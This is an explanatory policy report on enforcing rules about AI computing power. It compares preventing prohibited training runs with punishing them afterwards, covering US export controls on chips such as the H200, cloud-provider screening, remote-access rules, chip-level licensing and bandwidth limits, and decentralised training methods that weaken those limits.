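# Preventing or punishing prohibited AI development: two ways to enforce rules on computing power

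## What compute enforcement is and when it can act

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Some governments restrict who may buy it, and several jurisdictions attach legal duties to AI models trained with a great deal of it. Authorities can enforce such rules in two broad ways. They can keep a forbidden project from getting or using compute, which is ex ante prevention, or they can find out about the project afterwards and penalise whoever ran it, which is an ex post sanction. The difference matters because a fine does not delete the computer file that a forbidden project produces.

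### Chips, training runs and thresholds

Developers train and run large AI models on AI chips, which are specialised data-centre processors. Analysts often measure a stock of these chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. To train a model, a developer links thousands of chips into a cluster and uses them to process a very large amount of text or other data, while software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called model weights, to improve its output. After training, the weights are a file that the developer can copy like any other. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it takes perhaps a few dozen chips.

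The size of a training run is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. An H100 chip can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10^25 operations and about 145 days to perform 10^26.

Those two numbers are also the best-known compute thresholds, amounts of compute above which a legal rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. California set its threshold at 10^26 operations in 2025. That count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Only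 developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must disclose a governance framework, according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so a small new company could train a very large model without having to disclose one.

None of these rules forbids training a large model. A developer who crosses the EU's threshold has to notify the Commission and to assess and reduce the risks. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most powerful models, and all three states' laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A ban on certain training runs could also set a threshold in operations, with a harsher consequence for crossing it. Both kinds of rule would have the same weakness, because training compute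 is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms get more out of each operation. The AI Act therefore obliges the Commission to amend its threshold when the state of the art requires it.

Export controls act earlier, by restricting who can own the hardware needed for training rather than regulating particular training runs. An export control forbids sending certain goods abroad or requires a government licence to do so. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. In October 2022 it prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and put tight limits on the equipment for making them. It revised the rules a year later.

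### Why authorities can police computing power

Besides compute, an AI developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues single out compute because it has four properties that the other inputs mostly lack.

Large computing clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needed permits and a grid connection. But satellite images of the building can't show what the machines inside are computing, and most large data centres do ordinary work unrelated to AI.

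Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by disconnecting them. Once an algorithm is published, nobody can keep others from using it. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Computing power is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but can't measure talent this way. Very few companies design and make the chips. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. These market shares can change, but while they last, a rule that binds a few companies affects nearly every buyer in the world.

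The four properties apply only to large amounts of compute, so they don't help regulators control a dangerous specialised model that someone can train with little compute. They also don't help much once a finished model reaches someone who would misuse it. Sastry and colleagues give this second limit as their main reason for regulating the development of the most advanced models and not only their use. Copies of a model run on too little hardware for a regulator to find them all, and thieves can steal even the weights that a developer keeps secret.

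### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

Sastry and colleagues define enforcement as "a regulator's capacity to prevent or respond to violations of rules". Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe it only as the ability to respond to violations. That narrower meaning is closer to ordinary speech, in which a speeding ticket counts as enforcement but a speed bump does not. The wider definition also covers refusing a chip sale before anyone has broken a rule. This report uses the wider definition because it is about how to divide the work between prevention and punishment.

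The economic analysis of law offers a finer division. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies enforcement methods by the type of sanction, the stage at which someone acts, and who acts. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) sets out the three stages.

The state can intervene before an act, usually by making it impossible. Shavell's example is a fence that keeps polluters away from a reservoir. The state can also intervene after the act, whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel for operating without sprinklers even though there has been no fire. Or it can wait for harm, as in accident law, where the victim sues and the injurer pays. At the reservoir, the state could instead fine anyone caught dumping waste, or make the polluter pay once people downstream fall ill.

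The stages describe when the state acts, which can differ from when the measure has its effect. The state imposes a fine after a violation, but the threat of the fine is meant to deter people beforehand. A fence does not rely on deterrence, so it works even on people who do not know or care about the penalty.

### One project from purchase to harm

Suppose a country forbids any training run above 10^26 operations without a licence, and an invented company called Marram decides to do one anyway.

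Marram first tries to buy chips abroad. The exporting government can refuse the licence, and the seller can turn down the order after know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who the buyer is and who is behind it. Both would have to guess how Marram would use the chips, because it has not trained anything yet. Sastry and colleagues call steering chips towards some users and away from others a blunt tool because it depends on knowing in advance who is likely to do harm.

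Suppose Marram gets 2,000 chips, too few for its purpose, and rents another 20,000 from a cloud provider. The provider can run the same checks, refuse the contract, or report a job of that size to the regulator. Because the chips stay in its building, it can also disconnect Marram at any time during the contract, which a seller cannot do after delivery.

Then the training starts. By the calculation above, the rented cluster needs about 145 days to reach the legal limit, so the authority has several months to stop the run before it breaks the law, but only if it knows about the run. The AI Act requires developers to give such notice. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for a high-impact model or of learning that its model will meet it. Developers can know this in advance because they plan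 large runs and allocate the compute up front, as the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* explains. An honest developer can thus file early. Marram will not file, so the authority has to rely on the cloud provider or on the chips themselves. Chip designers could, for example, limit how many chips can exchange data at full speed, or build in a digital licence that the regulator must keep renewing. Sastry and colleagues discuss both and call such mechanisms highly speculative.

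On about day 146 Marram crosses the line. From now on the authority can punish the run as well as stop it.

A few days later Marram finishes and copies the weights to servers in three countries. Copying takes hardly any computing power, so controls on chips do not affect this step. The authority can order Marram to delete or secure the file, seize the servers it knows about, and penalise disobedience.

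Next Marram releases the model. At this stage the European Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, under the provision on the European Commission's *Article 93* page. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, though the EU's AI Office regards technical discussions with developers as its first tool, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the office's projected staff and budget look inadequate for the task of enforcement. Serving a popular model to a large public takes thousands of chips, so a cloud provider that cuts Marram off can close the public service, but it cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

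Finally, someone uses the model to break into a hospital's network, and patients are hurt. The hospital and the patients can sue, prosecutors can bring charges, and the regulator can have the system shut down wherever it finds it running. Shavell argues that leaving enforcement to victims works well when they naturally know who injured them, as after most car accidents. But a hospital hit by a cyberattack may not know whose model the attacker used. Sastry and colleagues suggest that records of compute use could help investigators identify who deployed a model, if they can first trace the output to that model.

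### Punishing the run or punishing the damage

In Marram's story, "after the fact" could mean day 146 or the day of the attack on the hospital. A penalty for the unlicensed run is an act-based sanction, while damages for the hospital are a harm-based one. People who call for "ex post enforcement" of AI rules may mean either, and the two have different requirements.

The EU's fines are act-based, so they can apply even if nobody was hurt. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently infringing the AI Act. Refusing to hand over documents can be enough for a fine. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent would be €6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million.

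Shavell uses a small example to show why the choice of sanction can matter. An act brings the person who does it a gain of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the gain, so the state wants to discourage the act. If the person pays only when harm occurs, they must have at least 500 to lose, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50, which equals the gain. Someone with assets of 300 will go ahead, because their expected loss is at most 30. If the state instead imposes a penalty of 100 that is sure to follow the act itself, assets of 50 are enough to deter. Lawyers call a violator who is too poor to pay the damages judgment-proof, and almost any company might be judgment-proof for a rare but very large harm.

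Act-based sanctions also have a drawback: an authority that punishes an act without waiting for harm lacks the evidence of danger that harm would provide. It must decide beforehand which acts are dangerous enough to penalise. A compute threshold is one such decision, applied to all training runs at once based on their size.

### Measures that both punish and prevent

Suppose the authority fines Marram and also bars every chip seller and cloud provider from serving it for five years. The ban is both a penalty for the run Marram has finished and a preventive measure against the next one. Sastry and colleagues describe both uses: a regulator can reduce the flow of compute to actors it thinks likely to break the rules, or do so "as a penalty for past violations". Imprisonment also has both uses in Shavell's scheme, as a way to keep a person from committing bad acts and as a sanction.

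In Shavell's basic model, a person chooses a single act. He notes that in a more detailed model with a series of acts, the state might prevent one act because of another, such as by taking away a gun because its owner has been waving it about. AI development is also a series of acts, so "ex ante" and "ex post" are unclear unless we specify which act they refer to. If Marram committed a violation by lying to get its cloud contract, disconnecting it on day 100 of its run comes after that violation but before the forbidden training is complete.

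A ban on chip sales may punish a developer without preventing harm, or it may do neither. If Marram already owns all the chips it needs, a ban on new sales will neither hurt it much nor stop it. If Marram only wants to exploit the weights it has, the ban may still lose it future business but will prevent none of the harm that this model can do. Punishment and prevention may also require bans of different lengths, since a penalty should be in proportion to the offence, while there is reason to keep a preventive measure in place as long as the danger lasts.

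Sastry and colleagues describe export controls on compute as arguably, at least in part, a penalty for past violations. That description fits a company that loses access to compute after diversion, which is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid. It fits a university in a controlled country much less well, since the university may have broken no rule. The controls apply to the university purely as prevention, because they target whole countries and organisations thought to pose an unacceptable risk of harmful use.

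## Refusing chips and cloud access

A government that wants to keep AI computing power from someone can refuse an export licence for the chips or have cloud providers turn the customer away. Neither measure needs new hardware. Both depend on how much the decision-maker knows about the customer, but they differ in what the authority can still do if it approves a customer and later regrets it.

### From licence application to delivery

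Suppose an American company wants to sell 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips to an internet firm in Shanghai. The company first checks whether it needs a licence to export H200s to China. American rules classify AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 16,000, and the H200 is about as fast, with better memory. Chips of this class need a licence to go to China, so the company applies to BIS.

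BIS and other agencies then check whether the rules bar the buyer and whether the chips would be used for a forbidden purpose, such as a military one. They also check who owns the buyer, because the controls still apply when a Chinese company orders through a subsidiary in another country.

Whether a license application succeeds depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to make an exception. Under case-by-case review, they have no default answer. Until January 2026 the H200 faced a presumption of denial for China, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory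 bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to case-by-case review. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. A presumption of denial therefore also prevents sales by discouraging companies from applying.

To get the more lenient review, the exporter must certify that the buyer has security procedures and know-your-customer checks that keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other jurisdictions, or whose parent company is. In addition, the sale must not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from them, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. These supply conditions work as a quota on the whole country and don't distinguish dangerous buyers from harmless ones.

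If BIS grants the licence, the chips travel from Taiwan through the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample to confirm that they are no more capable than the application says. The detour also lets the US government collect a 25 per cent tariff, as Tang and Tran (2026) explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Once the chips leave for Shanghai, BIS depends largely on the buyer's promises, and Tang and Tran expect the licence conditions to be difficult to audit inside China.

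### What the H200 decision led to

Tang and Tran report that some researchers estimated the new policy would let Chinese organisations buy just under a million H200s. That would have been more than twice the expected Chinese output of comparable chips in 2026. Actual sales seem to have been far lower.

In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). More Chinese buyers had American licences by then, but deliveries remained negligible amid scrutiny in Washington and Beijing (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). Beijing was also approving imports selectively, and in some cases it reportedly required firms to buy Chinese chips alongside foreign ones. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under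 case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. The American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries, which Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise attributes to its wish to build demand for Chinese chips.

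American policy at the end of 2026 therefore allows for more chip sales to China than are taking place. The government reviews applications to sell H200s to China case by case, but the main seller has stopped shipping them. Applications to sell more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, still face a presumption of denial.

### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

A developer can also rent chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies renting out large amounts of compute act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. They compare this role to that of airlines, which keep records on passengers, verify their identities and deny boarding when the rules require it. Banks have similar duties under anti-money-laundering law.

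The proposal gives providers four roles. They would secure their data centres so that thieves can't take customers' model weights. They would keep records of how much compute each customer uses. They would verify customers' identities and some of what customers say about their work. They would enforce rules by refusing or limiting service, for example to a developer that lacks a required licence.

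Cloud providers already have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from the everyday running of a finished model, and to estimate how many operations the customer has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't currently tell what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. So a provider could enforce a limit of 10^26 operations fairly well, but would struggle to enforce a ban on training with certain kinds of data.

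The great advantage of the cloud is that rented chips stay in the provider's building, where the provider's systems control who can log in. If the contract or the law allows it, the provider can end access within minutes. A sold chip is often in a country where American officials have no power to seize anything. BIS can stop further deliveries, refuse the next order and penalise a buyer within its reach, but the delivered chips go on working. (Chips that need a regularly renewed licence to operate would change this.)

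Suspension also has limits, because a developer may be able to finish training on other chips. Suppose the cloud provider disconnects Marram, the invented company from the previous section, on day 100 of its 145-day run. Developers routinely save unfinished versions of their weights, and Marram has stored one elsewhere. It also owns 2,000 chips, a tenth of what it was renting. The remaining 45 days of work would take about 450 days on those chips. The suspension would delay the forbidden model by more than a year, but someone would have to find Marram's own chips in that time to prevent it.

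### American law on rented chips

For years, American export law placed few limits on cloud access to chips. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore legally rent the same chip in a third country.

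A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Under US export law, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a seller can't protect itself by choosing not to ask. BIS reviews licence applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that select products for shoppers or posts for social media users.

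"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to another law firm, Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 16,000 per chip, that is about 750 H100s. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, they would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The limit is far below the cluster size a developer would want for a very large run. But a threshold may have to be ten times lower than the job regulators care about if a customer can split that job across about ten clusters, as some members of Tang and Tran's working group pointed out. The rule also adds up the capacity of data centres networked to work as one.

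The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

American law now covers remote access, but mainly through conditions on chips that go abroad. Wiley's lawyers write that the rule narrows the old exception for cloud services without entirely overturning it. Chips that never leave the United States are a harder case, because renting them to a foreigner involves no shipment. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would address this more directly by amending the main export control statute. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that BIS could then control remote access itself where the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

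The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page lists Senate passage as pending. On 3 December the committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China, which committee members want to add to the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It is unclear whether the Remote Access Security Act is one of them. A milder bill from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

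### How customers get past a refusal

An official who reviews an application sees a description of the buyer, which may be false. Shell companies can hide who will benefit from a purchase, and Tang and Tran cite reports that users linked to China have rented cloud capacity through intermediaries that concealed their identity. A true description can also become false later, because an honest buyer can resell chips or start renting them to someone else. The November rule requires the owner or operator to get a new licence when a data centre's use changes in this way, but this works only if the owner reports the change or someone else notices it.

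Refusals also come too late for chips customers already have. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies on a large scale before the November rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters only to operators that still want to buy American chips. Morrison Foerster also considers the rule's legal position on these older installations open to challenge.

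Customers whom American providers refuse may find a provider elsewhere, so Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many countries essential. The November rule partly solves this problem by covering foreign data centres that use American chips. It binds a Malaysian provider that runs on Nvidia hardware, for example, but not a provider that runs entirely on Chinese chips.

Sellers and cloud providers also have a conflict of interest, since every refusal costs them money. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. Some cloud companies also develop AI models or have close ties to a developer, so they would be judging projects in which they have a stake. Heim and colleagues therefore want the duties to cover a company's internal use of its chips as well.

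Officials can also have reasons to approve requests. Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The Treasury and the National Security Council, however, wrote the November rule, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). For private gatekeepers, the usual remedy is to penalize them for accepting customers they should have refused, so prevention depends partly on deterrence.

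### Blocking the innocent and admitting the guilty

Any screening procedure blocks some innocent customers and admits some violators. When violators are rare, most of the customers it blocks are innocent, even if it is accurate.

In a hypothetical cloud market with 10,000 customers, 100 intend to break the rules. A check correctly flags 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, so it flags 90 violators and 495 innocent customers. If the provider refuses everyone flagged, only about 15 per cent of its refusals are correct, and 10 violators still get access.

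The provider could make the check stricter, so that it flags 99 per cent of violators and 20 per cent of innocent customers. Or it could keep the original check and apply it only to large customers. Suppose only 500 customers rent enough compute to break the rule, including all 100 violators.

| Screening policy | Violators refused | Violators admitted | Innocent customers refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
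|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original check, all 10,000 customers | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Stricter check, all 10,000 customers | 99 | 1 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Original check, 500 largest customers | 90 | 10 | 20 | 82% |

The best policy depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With the original check on all customers, the provider turns away 5.5 innocent customers for every violator, so refusal is worthwhile if admitting one violator does more than 5.5 times as much harm as refusing one innocent customer. The stricter check catches nine more violators but wrongly refuses 1,485 more customers, or 165 for each additional violator caught. That could still be justified if a single violator might cause a catastrophe, but it would be far too many wrongful refusals to enforce a rule about paperwork.

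The third policy does so much better because it leaves small customers alone, and this is the best argument for compute thresholds in cloud screening. A threshold works only if violators need to be large customers. If they can spread their work over many small accounts, the provider has to lower the threshold, which brings innocent small customers back into the screening. Tang and Tran note that spotting coordinated accounts would probably also require providers to compare usage patterns, payments and identities across customers. That surveillance would fall mostly on researchers, start-ups and ordinary companies.

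A presumption of denial for a whole country blocks nearly every applicant. It lets through few of the wrong customers among those who apply openly, but it shuts out harmless universities and hospitals along with military laboratories. The exemption for recommender systems is meant to reduce these wrongful refusals, although a provider may find it hard to confirm that a customer's system qualifies.

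### Whether bans defeat themselves

Economists commonly object that banning a good people badly want makes it scarce, which raises its price and makes evasion more profitable. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 where it is legal and $50,000 where it is banned. Anyone who can move it across the border for less than $20,000, including the risk of being caught, makes a profit. If the authorities close one route, the price rises again and the remaining routes become more profitable. Legal sales with a 25 per cent tariff would bring the price down to $37,500 and leave a smuggler a margin of at most $7,500. But this works only if buyers can get enough chips legally, and both the American volume cap and Beijing's import policy have prevented that for the H200.

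The usual reply is that a ban can succeed without stopping every chip. Smugglers may earn more per chip even as fewer chips arrive. A laboratory with $300 million to spend can buy 10,000 chips at the legal price but only 6,000 at the smugglers' price. It also waits longer for smuggled chips and can't count on the manufacturer to repair them.

The second half of the objection is that a ban encourages substitutes. It guarantees domestic chipmakers a home market and gives developers a reason to get more out of the hardware they have. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a far lower price than its American rivals by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. The commentary concedes that export controls do seem to limit the compute available to Chinese companies.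 It recommends adding further layers of control, including checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud, because getting around several at once is harder.

The events of 2026 support parts of both positions. In favour of the objection, Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, so the ban has not kept its main targets away from the hardware. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the outlet that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. If so, the ban pushed some developers to rent chips instead of owning them. Renting still gives them access to the banned chips, but it also lets somebody else switch the machines off, and the November rule is meant to make use of this.

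Beijing held back H200 imports that Washington had approved, and Tang and Tran saw no sign that the policy was altering China's effort to build its own chips and software. This weakens the argument about substitutes, because if American bans drove that effort, relaxing one should have reduced it. The bans may well have started the effort or sped it up, but by 2026 lifting one was not enough to reverse it. New H200 sales would therefore relieve China's shortage of compute without creating much lasting dependence on American suppliers.

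Tang and Tran also warn that chip controls and cloud controls affect each other. Tighter cloud rules may push customers back to buying chips, legally or illegally, while easier chip sales reduce demand for renting. In the same week of November 2026, Nvidia announced the end of its H200 shipments and BIS restricted remote access. Pressure on smuggling routes and Chinese chip factories should therefore increase, but the effect on Chinese developers will not be visible until at least spring 2027, after the deadline for existing data centres.

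## Limits built into the chips

Several proposals would build controls into chips so that an authority could stop the chips from working even after they are sold. Before computing, a chip would verify that it has an unexpired permit, identify the chips connected to it, or confirm that it has approval from one or more authorities. These controls are called hardware-enabled mechanisms.

### A licence that runs out

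*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version called offline licensing. The regulator issues a small file for each chip, containing the chip's identity number, a licence serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it, holds a matching public key that can verify a signature but can't produce one. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under seven days at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles per second.

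The chip then works through these steps:

1. On starting, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware, so that the owner can't load a version without the licence check.
2. It searches its memory for a licence with its own identity number, a serial number higher than any it has used, a plausible allowance and a valid signature.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally. Otherwise it reports an error and refuses to compute.
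4. The meter counts down during use. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

None of this needs a network connection. The owner of an isolated data centre can email the chips' identity numbers to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

Petrie estimated that a firmware update could bring the mechanism to existing chips within about a year. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already verifies its firmware, blocks a return to older versions and has some memory that is hard to tamper with. That memory may be small, which would limit how often the regulator can renew licences. If a chip can record only 100 used licences over a five-year life, each licence has to last about 18 days, or about three months if it can record only 20.

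The licence limits only how long a chip can run, so a licensed chip can train a forbidden model as easily as a permitted one. A smuggled chip stops working when its allowance runs out, unless the smuggler also deceives the regulator with a false application. Someone with physical access to a chip and expensive equipment might defeat the check, though Petrie thinks this would be hard to do reliably on thousands of chips.

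### Renewal instead of one decision at the sale

Officials granting an expiring licence need to predict what a buyer will do only until the next renewal, rather than for as long as the chips last, as they must with an ordinary export licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a pause button that governments could press even after the hardware is in use.

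When Marram lost its cloud contract on day 100, its training run needed another 45 days on the rented cluster. Marram could still finish the run on its own 2,000 chips in about 450 days. Suppose those chips need a new licence every 30 days and got their last one on day 90. The authority learns of the run on day 100 and issues no more licences, so the chips stop on day 120. Between day 100 and day 120 they do as much work as the rented cluster did in two days, which leaves the run 43 cluster-days short of completion.

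Renewals also give the authority more chances to catch a violator. If it has a probability p of discovering the project before each renewal, its chance of discovering it within k renewals is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 145-day run on 30-day licences requires four renewals. If p is 30 per cent, the authority has a 76 per cent chance of catching the project, compared with 30 per cent for a single check at the sale. The formula assumes that the checks are independent, so repeated checks don't help if the authority reads the same false documents every month.

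Mistakes also become easier to correct. A university wrongly denied a renewal can't use its chips until it wins its appeal, whereas one wrongly denied an export licence never gets the chips. Officials could therefore approve some doubtful buyers they would otherwise have to refuse.

The drawback is that chips stop if the regulator does nothing. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, puts the world's stock of AI compute at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. If each were one chip, monthly licences would require almost 190 million renewals a year, nearly all of them automatic. Short licences stop a violator quickly but leave honest data centres little time if the licensing office breaks down. Long licences, or spare ones that an owner has saved up, give honest data centres more time but also let a violator run for longer. Petrie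 suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

### Full speed only among approved chips

A regulator could also restrict each chip's connections instead of its speed, because the chips in a large training run normally have to exchange results constantly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version from the research organisation RAND called the "fixed set". Each chip belongs to a pod of pre-approved chips and checks whether any chip it connects to is in that pod. Chips in the same pod communicate at full speed, while connections outside it still work, but slowly. One proposal would cap traffic outside the pod at less than one gigabyte per second.

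If chips can connect only within a fixed set, or pod, a university can buy a few dozen and use them for almost anything without asking permission again. Sastry and colleagues see this limit as a way to reduce the trade-offs of denying chips altogether, although it could also disrupt harmless work that needs many connected chips. It can't stop anyone from training a dangerous model small enough for one pod, or from running thousands of copies of a finished model, since the copies don't need to communicate with each other.

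### Training over slow links

The fixed set works only if large training runs need fast links between all their chips, and this is becoming less true. In the standard method, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, process different data and average their proposed changes to the weights after every step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over a typical home connection would take about 5,000 years.

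A method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, has the groups communicate less often. Each of M groups starts from the same weights θ and trains alone for H steps, reaching its own weights θ_m. The groups then share only their total changes and use the average, (1/M) Σ (θ − θ_m), to update the common model. This cuts communication by a factor of H, and the developers found only a small loss of quality with H as high as 500. Compressing the changes before sending them reduces the traffic further.

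In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used such methods to train a model with 72 billion weights over the ordinary internet. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They alternated 20 minutes of computing with about 70 seconds of exchanging compressed changes, so the chips were working 94.5 per cent of the time. Each group needed no more than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The proposed cap of one gigabyte (8,000 megabits) per second is 16 times that download rate, so it would not have slowed this run.

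The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6 per cent after training on nearly twice as much text in a conventional data centre, but it dates from 2023. The Covenant run took about 5 × 10^23 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). That is about 1/200 of California's threshold of 10^26.

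Large companies are working on the same problem. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers trained models with up to 9 billion weights on eight separate groups of chips that didn't wait for one another. The method needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and matched the quality of standard training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-weight model was trained this way across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is slower than the proposed cap.

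Volunteers can take part in decentralised training too. *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, describes a 40-day run on 330 machines whose owners joined and left as they liked. Most of the machines had consumer graphics cards. Two years earlier, Sastry and colleagues had called massively decentralised training on gaming hardware technically infeasible.

Slow links still make training less efficient. In tests with 1.5 billion weights, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found a clear trade-off at low bandwidth between keeping the chips busy and getting a good model. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect as cutting compute 1.5-fold, and that 10,000 groups would need six times the operations. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Their compute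 was growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for conventional training, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips.

That is less reassuring for the fixed set, because a company or state that has bought 20,000 restricted chips already has the compute. Suppose it divides them into 64 pods of about 300. If every eightfold increase in the number of pods multiplies training time by 1.5, a 145-day run would take 2.25 times as long, or about 326 days. On these rough figures, the fixed set would delay a forbidden model by about six months, which would give an authority more time to find the project but wouldn't prevent it. A much tighter cap would delay the model longer but do more harm to legitimate users. Ansari found no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would block the largest runs without restricting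 other high-performance computing.

Expiring licences still work on chips joined by slow links, because those chips use up their allowances too. They fail only on chips that have no licence check, such as the graphics cards in the *Agora* run.

### Switching chips off from a distance

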